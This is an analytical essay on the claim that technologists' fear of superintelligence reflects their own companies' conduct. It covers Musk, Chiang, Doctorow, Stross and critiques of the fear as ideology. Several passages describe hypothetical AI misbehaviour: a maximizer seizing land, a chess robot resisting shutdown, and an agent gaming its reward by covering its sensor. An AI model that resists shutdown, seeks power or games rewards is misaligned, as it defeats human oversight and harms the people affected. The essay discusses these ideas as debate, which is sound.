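# The Claim That Tech Leaders' Fear of Superintelligence Is a Projection of Their Own Corporate Conduct

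## What tech leaders say they fear, and what the critics answer

The projection thesis is the claim that technology leaders fear superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, because they imagine it behaving as their own companies do. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument in December 2017 in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay for BuzzFeed News, and other writers have argued similarly. Some critics add that the fear benefits the companies, and some conclude that there is nothing to be afraid of. People who take the danger seriously reply that the character of those who worry about a machine is a poor guide to what the machine will do.

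### The warnings of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence. He compared its developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. "Doesn't work out," Musk added. He also leaned toward regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose advisory board he had joined some months before.

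The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his own warning that December, when an interviewer asked him about the new software behind his speech system. He said that the simple AI of the day was very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he argued that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

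Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also voiced concern in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He also wrote that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned" (the full answer is in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*).

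In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of the US National Governors Association that AI threatened civilization as a whole, unlike older targets of regulation such as plane crashes and faulty drugs, and that governments had to act before it caused harm. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported that he also blamed competition. Unless a regulator made every company pause, Musk said, shareholders would ask why their firm was not building AI faster when its rival was. Morris also reported his example of a possible harm, an AI that starts a war through hacking and disinformation to push up investments in the defense industry. The AI in this example acts like a ruthless investor, and Musk thought ordinary market pressure was bringing such machines closer.

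Not everyone in the industry agreed with him. Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC in 2014 that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, spoke of AI as a possible force for good. There was suspicion of Musk's motives too. As KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* recalled, the journalist Maureen Dowd had reported in Vanity Fair earlier in 2017 that his critics thought him less interested in saving the world than in "buffing his brand". Six years later he started an AI company of his own, a turn that Pastis (2023) noted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*

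Musk also gave the example at the centre of the dispute in Dowd's article. As Chiang retells it, someone tells an AI to pick strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, and it may work out that it can get the most strawberries by destroying civilization and covering the Earth's whole surface with strawberry fields. The AI has no grudge against people, who die as a side effect of a harmless-sounding job that nothing told it to stop doing. Unlike Hawking and Gates, Musk named a goal that a dangerous machine would pursue and described how it would pursue it, so critics could recognise corporate conduct in his example.

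### The ideas behind the example

Musk's story closely resembles an older one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it depends on several ideas that philosophers and computer scientists developed before 2017.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. In his view, corporations do not qualify either. They can do things no single person can, but their parts are too loosely connected to count as one intellect, and they do much worse than one person at many tasks.

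A company can still be an optimizer, a broader term for anything that steers events toward a goal or measure. A chess program steers toward checkmate, a firm toward profit, and natural selection toward more offspring, even though it has no mind. Much of the argument about Silicon Valley is about how much an optimizer made up of people has in common with one that isn't.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes how researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad points out that misalignment can also be trivial, as in a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, so a frightening forecast requires much worse misalignment.

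Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is the imagined extreme, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because well-meaning programmers made a mistake, it resists every attempt to change that goal and converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Chen (2014) explained in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom meant the example to break the habit of picturing such machines as very clever human beings. The critics charge, in effect, that the example comes from the same habit, except that it pictures the machine as a company instead of a human being.

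According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could have a stupid goal, because nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argued that this skill can serve the goal of counting sand grains on an island as well as any other. The thesis is about what is possible and does not by itself make a sand-counting superintelligence likely.

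Many people still resist the idea. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine able to solve problems no human could solve would never step back and ask whether its course of action was a good idea. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the objection more generally, calling the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Bostrom had already offered an answer based on David Hume's view that a belief about what is good moves nobody to act without some accompanying desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that people would hate its plan and carry it out anyway. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for instance if a machine could plan superbly but lacked whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

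Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated it with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. It also has a reason to collect more resources if those would improve its play. How strongly such reasons would influence an agent is disputed. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is one of these shared means.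 He thinks the idea may predict rather little about an agent whose final goals are unknown, though it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, such as the paperclip maximizer.

In the strawberry story, the makers wanted fruit for people to eat, but they built a machine with a goal that did not include people. The machine's intelligence does not correct that goal. More land would help it grow more strawberries, and so would preventing interference from anyone who wants the land for something else.

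### Four claims that people run together

Chiang says this story appeals to technologists because they are used to entities that act this way. Every tech startup, he writes, wishes it could grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, as the strawberry machine does. He the notion of superintelligence is vague enough that people could equally picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems too abstract for humans to follow, but Silicon Valley pictures "no-holds-barred capitalism". He concludes that billionaires like Gates and Musk expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted". Chiang does not use the word "projection". The blogger Scott Alexander introduced it in a hostile reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), where he described it as unconsciously attributing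 to others the traits people would rather not think about in themselves. The thesis fits Musk's example better than it fits Gates's answer on Reddit, in which Gates did not discuss how a superintelligence would behave.

Around this thesis there are four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- (a) Companies resemble the feared machine.
- (b) Tech leaders fear the machine because of that resemblance.
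- (c) The fear serves the companies.
- (d) Therefore the danger is not real.

These claims need different evidence. Anyone can check (a) by comparing how firms behave with how machines behave in the stories. Establishing (b) is much harder, because it requires knowing how particular people formed their beliefs. Claim (c) is about who gains, and it can be true even when a warning is entirely sincere. Only (d) is about AI, and only (d) bears directly on whether a superintelligence would harm anyone.

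A person can hold any of the first three claims without the fourth. Omohundro is close to an example for (a). He thinks the chess robot's reasons apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees, and he concludes that engineers need a rigorous way to design safe goals. For (b), a burglar who fits three locks to his own door because he assumes everybody steals is projecting, but there may well be other burglars on his street. For (c), firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger.

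Chiang accepts (a) and (b) but is wary of (c), at least as a charge of deliberate deceit. He thinks the fears are "probably genuine". If they were a ploy by Google and Facebook to distract the public from what they do with users' data, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, should have been giving the loudest warnings, yet Zuckerberg was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang adds that genuine fears don't have to reflect a real threat, and that these reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. The first point is fair, since a sincere fear can be mistaken. The second explains why technologists are afraid instead of assessing the threat, and so moves from (b) to (d) without an argument.

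He does have a separate reason for calm. The program AlphaGo Zero had become the best Go player in the world within days by playing against itself, but its techniques were of no use for tasks in the physical world, and a robot that could scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. This is the right kind of reason for (d) because it is about machines, but it is about the machines of 2017, and later ones can overturn it.

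Inferring (d) from (b) or (c) alone commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false solely by where it came from. A man who expects rain because his knee aches may have a poor reason and still be right. The origin of a belief can matter in other ways, though, especially when the listener has little to go on except the speaker's word.

The governors were partly in that position in July 2017. Morris reported that Musk told them he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned about it. He was asking them to trust him, so they had good reason to ask what he stood to gain. Judging the argument about the chess robot doesn't require such trust, because anyone can look for its weak step, as Thorstad does, without knowing anything about the person who thought of it.

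Governments face warnings about both superintelligence and corporate power, and the evidence does not yet settle the choice between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, treats loss of control over AI as a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain. Chiang would rather governments focused on the power that Google, Facebook and Amazon already have, and those companies' conduct may be reason enough to do so. It is much less clear that their conduct justifies dismissing a warning about superintelligence because of who gives it.

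## The argument of Doctorow, Chiang and Stross that the feared machine is a company

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction novelist and digital-rights campaigner, likened the feared machine to a company in 2015, before Chiang did. Charles Stross, another science-fiction novelist, gave a talk on the same theme in the month Chiang's essay came out. Doctorow has since described the three of them as sharing one view. All three think companies resemble the feared machine, but Doctorow and Chiang differ over whose fear the resemblance explains, and Stross hardly tries to explain anyone's fear.

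### Doctorow and the fears of audiences

In *Skynet Ascendant*, a column in the July 2015 issue of the magazine Locus, Doctorow argued that science fiction, his own trade, predicts the future badly, but that its successful stories show what people hope for and dread when they buy them. After the Second World War, while the middle class grew and governments built highways, readers bought novels about cities in space. In the 1980s, as political power moved back toward investors, cyberpunk writers imagined a future in which the rich lived in orbiting hotels and skilled workers were disposable. By 2015, he thought, the impossible thing that held people's attention was rampant AI, such as Skynet, the computer system that sets out to destroy humanity in the Terminator films.

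He then argued that this fear of machines was "way out of proportion to their performance". Google's self-driving cars could only use roads that people had mapped by hand. The US National Security Agency could not name one terrorist plot that its mass surveillance had stopped, and targeted advertising was mostly hopeless. He concluded that people so frightened of such poor machines were probably afraid of corporations instead.

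In his comparison, a corporation runs on a kind of code made up of financial regulation and accounting practices, its body is spread across the whole economy, and it has no feelings about the people inside it. He calls humans its "inconvenient gut-flora". A body needs its gut bacteria but can replace any of them, and it fights the ones that cause trouble without hating them. He says a company treats its workers and opponents in much the same way. Musk's strawberry machine, which also bears people no grudge, appeared in print almost two years after this column.

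Doctorow's comparison is vivid, but his inference from popular films to corporations is weak. One reader commented under the column that zombies seemed to matter more to people than AI did, and suggested that zombies stood for the rebellious masses. Doctorow gives no way to tell which reading is right, or whether a popular monster stands for anything. His point about proportion also weakens as the machines improve, because less of the fear is then left for corporations to explain.

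He also later changed his explanation of why companies behave this way. In 2015 he wrote that corporate code "literally prohibits" empathy, because managers owe a duty to investors and must side with them whenever it is profitable to make a worker or customer miserable. By December 2017, in *Charlie Stross's CCC talk*, a post on the website Boing Boing, he was calling the duty to put profit above everything else a "lie". If it is a lie, managers have a choice and are using the duty as an excuse, which makes a company less like a machine that follows its program.

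### Chiang's essay, premise by premise

The essay that Chiang published in 2017 is about a much smaller group, the technologists who give the warnings. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. Superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could imagine it in almost any form with equal justification.
2. Silicon Valley imagines it in one form, as a machine that pursues growth and lets nothing stand in its way.
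3. The imagined machine lacks "insight", the ability to recognise and question one's own conduct, and so do corporations.
4. The imagined machine has no external controls, and the internet industry has had almost none.
5. So the fear reflects the people who hold it, who have given the machine the character of their own companies.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation. When something could take almost any form and one group keeps describing it the same way, it is natural to look for the reason in the group's own experience.

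The argument depends heavily on premise 1. Chiang's alternatives to the strawberry machine were a benevolent genie and a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems, and the orthogonality thesis supports his view that a very intelligent system could have either goal. Instrumental convergence is a problem for him, though, because a machine that cares only about theorems could still use more computers, and more land and electricity to run them. If that reasoning is sound, someone who has never worked for a startup could arrive at the idea of a machine that takes over everything, and the idea can be explained without reference to Silicon Valley.

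Chiang supports premise 2 with the conduct of particular firms. Facebook changed its motto from "Move fast and break things" to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", but he notes that the infrastructure it wanted to keep stable was its own. Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang writes that Uber presented this as disrupting the auto-loan business, while everyone else saw it as predatory lending. He imagines a superintelligence pitching its strawberry plan to an investor as a "long overdue disruption of global land use policy".

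The two companies do resemble the machine Musk described, but they are weaker evidence of what he was thinking, since he ran neither and his story closely follows Bostrom's. At most, people in Silicon Valley chose the philosopher's example because it felt familiar.

Premise 3 is the most original part of the essay. Psychologists use "insight" to mean a patient's awareness of being ill, and Chiang extends it to anyone's ability to see patterns in their own behaviour. He thinks it would be the best test of whether an AI had reached human-level cognition. The strawberry machine would fail this test, which puzzled him about such stories until he realised that corporations fail it too. The humans in charge are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and requires them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

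On this account, the managers may see clearly what they are doing and have no reason to stop. Bostrom similarly describes a superintelligence that could know people would hate its plan and carry it out anyway. The likeness is, if anything, closer than Chiang makes it, but both the managers and the machine lack a motive to stop, and self-knowledge would not give them one. Researchers can test whether actual AI systems can examine their own conduct, and the result cannot be inferred from facts about corporations.

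Premise 4 begins with a manifesto that John Perry Barlow published in 1996, which said that governments had no jurisdiction over cyberspace. Chiang says that people in technology have treated this as an axiom ever since, and he hears the same attitude in predictions about AI. If someone objects that humans would never give a machine so much autonomy, the forecaster answers that the objector has misunderstood and that the idea of an off button does not apply. Forecasters assume that the machine will ask only "who is going to stop me", which Chiang identifies as the mantra of the novelist Ayn Rand's followers in Silicon Valley.

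However, a superintelligence would escape control by outwitting people, whereas the internet companies were free of it because governments had left them alone. Musk is also a poor example of the Randian attitude, at least on AI, because he had spent part of that summer asking governors to regulate it.

Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He recalls a saying popularised by the critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Silicon Valley's capitalists, he says, imagine the world ending through capitalism. He adds that they had no objection to stopping at nothing when they did it themselves, and became concerned only when something else might do it better.

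Chiang does not accuse tech leaders of inventing their fear of superintelligence, because Zuckerberg, who would have benefited from a distraction, was complacent about AI. He has no doubt that Facebook's business is selling its users' data to advertisers, and points out that many app makers sell an ad-free version while Facebook did not.

Zuckerberg's complacency also counts against Chiang's conclusion. Facebook fits Chiang's description best, with its motto, its growth and its lack of outside control. If running such a company leads people to imagine superintelligence as a ruthless competitor, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened. One exception does not refute a claim about a tendency, but it does suggest that something besides running a growth-obsessed company separates the tech leaders who are afraid from those who aren't.

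Chiang finds it ironic that people discuss how to give a superintelligence "friendly" goals when society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. He suspects that friendly AI is just more fun to think about than industry regulation, much as surviving a zombie apocalypse is more fun to think about than global warming. He ends by saying the companies need the kind of wake-up call that people sometimes get from friends or therapists. They need not abandon capitalism, only "rethink the way they practice it" and behave better than the AIs they fear.

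The request is strange after premise 3. If the market punishes managers who act on their insight, asking them for more insight will not achieve much, and the obvious remedy is the regulation Chiang mentions earlier in the essay. In his later writing, he puts much more weight on outside pressure.

### Stross and the company as slow AI

Stross (2017) arrived at the comparison separately in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of his December keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. When a reader asked who had copied whom, he answered that his talk was half written when he came across Chiang's essay, and that he had been writing about the idea since 2010. Futurismic's *Aliens Among Us* (2010) quotes the earlier version, in which corporations were "non-human entities with non-human goals" and humanity was living in the aftermath of an alien invasion.

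In Leipzig, Stross compared corporations to computers instead of aliens. He calls them "slow AI", meaning artificial agents made of people and rules. He dates the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act let anyone create a separate legal person by registering a company for a fee. He also quotes the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd, who defined a corporation as many individuals united in one body that can own property, make contracts and go to court as if it were a single person. The people in a corporation are replaceable, like the cells of an animal. Even a chief executive can be removed for damaging the firm, as Harvey Weinstein was that autumn.

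Stross then asks what such a thing wants, and answers with the idea of instrumental convergence. A company may exist to make electric cars, brew beer or sell life insurance, but every company needs revenue, because without it the company goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over. Making money is therefore as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal. Omohundro's chess robot similarly has a reason to stay switched on.

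Stross loosely calls revenue both an instrumental goal and each company's hidden paperclip goal, but these are different things. A paperclip maximizer pursues paperclips for their own sake and can never have enough, whereas a brewer that sought money only to keep brewing could stop when it had plenty. On Stross's own account, predators push companies past that point, along with shareholders who want the highest possible return. A brewery with patient owners and weak rivals would therefore pursue revenue much less aggressively.

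Stross says Musk has an "obsessive fear" of the paperclip maximizer. He describes Tesla as a battery maximizer, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit, and SolarCity maximizes solar panels. He says all of them are built to seek the greatest return for shareholders even if that cooks the planet, and he calls Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror-blind". The charge of cooking the planet fits a solar panel maker poorly, and the passage works better as a joke about Musk than as evidence about his companies.

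The car industry is a stronger example. Cars need fuel stations, and fuel stations need oil, which according to Stross led to the occupation of Iraq. Cars also brought laws against jaywalking and suburbs where nobody can get around without a car. No single carmaker planned all this, but Stross sees the carmakers and the oil, road-building and insurance industries together as "a paperclip maximizing ecosystem" that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars. As in the strawberry story, making a harmless product leads to many deaths that nobody wanted.

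He is also fair about what kept the harm down. In the 1930s indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional. Cars of the 1950s came without seat belts as standard, and those of the 1970s had no crumple zones. Regulators changed that, and he regards regulation as the tool that societies already have for stopping maximizers from running amok. It fails in several ways:

- Companies pay for influence. Ernest Marples, the British transport minister in the 1960s, oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines during a boom in road building, while he owned shares in a company that built motorways.
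- Industries capture their regulators, because the people who understand a complicated business mostly come from it. Ajit Pai, who had just led the US communications regulator in voting to abolish its net-neutrality rules, was once a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon.
- Rules come too late. The European Union's requirement that websites warn users about cookies might have helped in the mid-1990s, but it took effect in 2011, when sites had other ways of tracking people. Europe's top court ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company started.

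Stross thinks that a true AI would be even harder to regulate than a company, because it would change faster than any legislature could. This is one of the few places where the comparison with companies makes the machine look more dangerous. People who worry about superintelligence could use his whole list to support the case for early action that Musk made to the governors.

But he dismisses the idea of a runaway, self-improving AI as a "warmed-over Christian heresy" and sees little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI is coming soon. He expects tools that no human can understand and that resemble human intelligence about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. The four dangers he describes all come from people and companies using such tools to aim propaganda at individual voters, fake videos, design addictive apps, and build apps that direct mobs to their victims. He correctly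 predicted that in less than a decade almost anyone would be able to fake a realistic video of a person they disliked. His doubts about self-directed AI look weaker now that companies sell agents that work through long tasks without supervision.

The idea of slow AI drew an objection from the start. *Aliens Among Us* sets Stross's 2010 post beside a reply by the economist Paul Krugman, who saw no "immortal hive-minds" at work in the financial crisis. He saw greedy individuals who used corporations such as Lehman Brothers and AIG to enrich themselves, and who often destroyed the corporation in the process. A maximizer designed to survive would have stopped them. Stross partly allows for this in 2017 when he says that existing slow AIs, unlike the simple paperclip maximizer, have several agendas at once, including the wishes of "whoever is currently in the driver's seat". This concession is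 sensible, but it makes the model much harder to use for prediction. A company may do something terrible because of its structure or just because of its boss, and only in the first case could we learn much about a machine from it.

### Who is projecting, and what

The word "projection" came from Doctorow. Summarising Stross's Leipzig talk for Boing Boing on 29 December 2017, before Alexander's hostile reply to Chiang, he wrote that captains of industry were "projecting their fears of the businesses they nominally command" onto computers. Chiang never uses the word, and Stross said in the talk only that Musk was failing to look in the mirror.

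Doctorow attributes this to Stross, but it goes further than what Stross said and differs from Chiang's diagnosis. In Chiang's essay, the leaders are ruthless themselves and expect the machine to be ruthless too. In Doctorow's sentence, they command their businesses only in name, are afraid of them, and have moved that fear to a safer object, somewhat like a man who shouts at his dog because he is afraid of his employer.

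The three versions also need different evidence. Doctorow's claim of 2015 is about millions of filmgoers, and a survey of what they fear and how they feel about large companies could support or undermine it. Chiang's is about a few dozen people, and checking it would require knowing how each of them came to worry about AI. Stross's main claim is that the history of companies is a guide to what AI will do. That could be true even if Musk got all his fears from a philosophy book, and it can be checked against what AI does.

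### From a diagnosis of billionaires to a rival danger

Chiang broadened his criticism after 2017. In March 2021, in the New York Times podcast *The Author Behind 'Arrival' Doesn't Fear AI*, Ezra Klein told him that many technologists and moral philosophers expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and asked what that worry reflected. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same was true of fears about most technologies. He asked Klein to imagine a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology because they would not expect a company to use it to take away their livelihoods.

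Chiang's remark is plausible about jobs, but it barely addresses Klein's question, since a good welfare state does not protect anyone from a machine that would take the land they live on. The remark also describes a different fear from the one in the 2017 essay, in which rich men saw their own conduct in an imaginary machine. It concerns ordinary people who expect harm from real companies and, by Chiang's own account, are right to.

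Chiang had separate reasons for thinking that superintelligence was far off. He told Klein that software was still simpler than an amoeba and would have to reach the level of an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee in turn. He thought that long before software could threaten people, people would be making it suffer, as they do animals. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang also argued in the New Yorker that month against the idea that programs could go on designing better versions of themselves without end. These arguments are about machines and should be answered on technical grounds. The sequence of animals has not been a good guide so far, because software learned to write essays and computer programs without first matching the abilities of a mouse.

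The fullest later statement is Chiang (2023), *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, published in the New Yorker that May. Chiang proposes comparing AI to McKinsey, the consulting firm that helped Purdue Pharma "turbocharge" its sales of the opioid OxyContin and helped make mass layoffs normal. Managers hire consultants partly so they can say they were following expert advice, and they can already say they were following "the algorithm", even when their own company commissioned it. AI researchers often compare a powerful AI to a genie, or to the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, to warn about badly worded wishes. Chiang thinks this misses the point of the Midas story, which is about greed.

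He then supposes that someone builds the AI safety researchers want, one that is entirely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. He argues that it could still do as much harm as McKinsey does, because of who would be giving the instructions. Building an AI that offered only public-spirited advice wouldn't help either, because large companies would choose one that increased shareholder value, just as they would pass over a consulting firm with too many principles.

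This argument is better than the one from 2017, and it does not depend on anyone's psychology. It shows that a large problem would remain even if misalignment were solved, though not that misalignment is harmless. The point about competition also gives some support to those who fear misalignment, because if companies reliably prefer the AI with fewer scruples, they may also prefer the one with fewer safety checks. Musk had told the governors something very similar about shareholders and rivals.

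Chiang says in the essay that he is "not very convinced" that AI might develop goals of its own and prevent people from turning it off. In his doomsday scenario, corporations, strengthened by AI, destroy the environment and the working class. "Capitalism is the machine that will do whatever it takes", he writes, to keep people from turning it off. His argument has moved from using the company to explain why some people fear a machine to treating the company as the danger.

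His remedies have changed as well. Instead of asking companies to wake up, he discusses regulation, labour unions and the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which workers facing layoffs at a British aerospace firm proposed 150 useful products to make instead. Management rejected the plan. He also recalls that General Electric's 1953 annual report boasted of how much the company paid in taxes and wages, and called job security "a prime company goal". This example is a problem for the theory of slow AI, because General Electric had shareholders in 1953 too. If it behaved so differently then, the ruthless maximizing comes at least partly from the period and its rules. A company can evidently be a milder optimizer, and someone hopeful about AI might say the same of machines.

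In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Crockett (2025) asked Chiang about "the alignment problem", the usual name for the task of making AI systems pursue what people want. Chiang doubted that the phrase referred to anything new. He asked why a big company behaves so much worse than its typical employee, and whether solving a math problem could fix that. Nobody should want ExxonMobil to have a perfectly obedient superhuman AI, he said, and ExxonMobil would never buy one that ignored its orders and did what was best for the world. AI researchers have reason to take his question about corporations seriously. If organisations made up of decent people regularly behave badly, then good intentions among the builders of an AI may also do little to ensure that it behaves well.

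Chiang and Stross have also offered another account of where tech leaders get their ideas. Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, records Chiang saying that Musk and Zuckerberg have read a lot of science fiction and taken "exactly the wrong lessons from it". Stross had made a similar complaint in a talk in Stuttgart in November 2023, quoted by Willison (2023), saying that the tech billionaires read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Both were explaining what these men build more than what they fear. But science fiction is full of machines that turn on their makers, so it could easily explain the fear too, and to the extent that it explains Musk's, his companies' conduct does not.

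Stross's most recent comment, from August 2026, is about language models. In *On the non-use of AI in my writing process*, quoted in *August 2026 AI links* (2026), he says he sees no reason to credit them with sentience. He argues that people evolved to look for intentions behind what they notice, as when they see droppings near a waterhole and suspect a lion, and so they assume a mind is behind a piece of text. That may explain why users grow attached to chatbots. It does little to rule out the danger of a paperclip maximizer, which needs a goal and the ability to pursue it but no feelings. Corporations have no feelings either, and Stross considered them dangerous in his Leipzig talk.

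### Doctorow's offer to Yoshua Bengio

Doctorow returned to the subject in April 2026 in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, a post on his site Pluralistic. He had just shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio expects AI to become superhuman and do terrible harm unless people prepare for it. He runs LawZero, an initiative to build safe and open AI as an international public good. Doctorow does not think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. He calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", which is harsher than anything Chiang said about motives in 2017.

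He compares Bengio's position to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they lose little if they are wrong and gain eternity if they are right. He objects that nobody could ever tell when this bet had been lost, because someone can always ask for more money. By his count, investors have already spent more than $1.4 trillion without producing a superintelligence, and he says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants another two or three trillion.

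This is a reasonable objection to the people funding superintelligence. But Bengio argues for precautions, which do not become foolish because the funders keep spending. The comparison with Pascal also fits poorly. Pascal's wager is notorious for letting a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweigh everything else, whereas Doctorow himself describes Bengio as "very certain" that superhuman AI is near. To refute him, Doctorow would need to show where Bengio is wrong about the evidence.

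The rest of the post is friendlier. Doctorow writes that he too is terrified of artificial lifeforms that humans made and can no longer control, and that have taken over legislatures and courts, but he means limited liability corporations, which already exist. To fight them he wants international digital public goods, meaning software that anyone can inspect and that no American company can switch off remotely. Bengio also wants international digital public goods, so Doctorow proposes that they work together and start with the ones Doctorow needs. Once the companies are beaten, he says, the people trying to build a superintelligence may no longer be able to afford it. If the danger remains, he promises to help Bengio fight it, along with the programmers who helped beat the companies.

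The deal is attractive if there is plenty of time, because the companies Doctorow wants to weaken include some that are trying to build the machine Bengio fears. But if Bengio is right that superhuman AI is close, accepting the deal would mean putting the more urgent job second. Still, Doctorow doesn't try to explain Bengio's fear away. Bengio, a scientist who wants AI to be a public good, would be hard to describe as a billionaire whose fear comes from his own business methods, and Doctorow calls the doomers who share his worries about corporate power "kindred spirits".

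## The argument that the fear serves the companies that voice it

Doctorow's remark that worrying about intelligent AI is a distraction or a marketing ploy is about the worry's effects. Critics of such effects often use "ideology" to mean a set of beliefs that sustains an unequal arrangement of power, partly by misrepresenting it. People who spread an ideology usually believe it, so the fears can be ideological even if Chiang was right that they are genuine.

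### Three ways a belief can be ideological

In a 1981 book, the philosopher Raymond Geuss set out three grounds for calling beliefs ideological, a passage Eagleton (1994) reprinted in *Ideology*. The beliefs may contain a certain kind of mistake, they may support an unjust arrangement, or people may hold them for motives they hide from themselves. Geuss calls these the epistemic, functional and genetic forms of criticism.

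The mistakes he lists include taking something people do for a natural process outside their control, taking one group's interest for everyone's, and treating a self-fulfilling belief as an ordinary prediction. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, finds all of these in the technology industry in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. Executives say that artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as people in every area, is coming whether anyone likes it or not. O'Sullivan thinks they really mean "you can't stop us". In his view, they present a race for profit as a mission for humanity, and their forecasts attract the money and researchers that help the forecasts come true.

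This is a good criticism of the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, but it does not address the belief that superintelligence would be dangerous. Many people who think it would be dangerous reject the idea that it is inevitable, since they want governments to slow or stop the work. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that treaties could limit the most dangerous research. Someone terrified of superintelligence could agree to both. And if forecasts of superintelligence can be self-fulfilling, as he argues, because enough money can build it, then a warning about it deserves more attention.

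The functional criticism does not depend on anyone having made a mistake. Geuss notes that a set of beliefs can hide a society's conflicts by drawing attention away from them, even if every belief in the set is true. A company that would rather not discuss its warehouses could therefore benefit from talking about superintelligence even if the danger is real. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, point out that functional theories usually go further and say that the beliefs exist because they support the unjust order. That claim needs more evidence, since many beliefs benefit people who did nothing to produce them. There would have to be some way for the benefit to help cause the belief. Investors might, for example, prefer founders who talk about the most important machine in history, so that people who sincerely believe in such a machine end up running the companies.

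Geuss is most cautious about the genetic criticism, because it can easily become the genetic fallacy. He thinks it might avoid the fallacy when people hold a belief only because of a motive they could not admit, so that admitting the motive would leave them no reason to keep the belief. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that superintelligence is dangerous and that he must therefore build it before someone worse does. If he admitted to himself that he was ambitious, Omohundro's argument about the chess robot would still support his belief that superintelligence is dangerous, but he might find much less to support his belief that he must build it.

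### How a warning could pay

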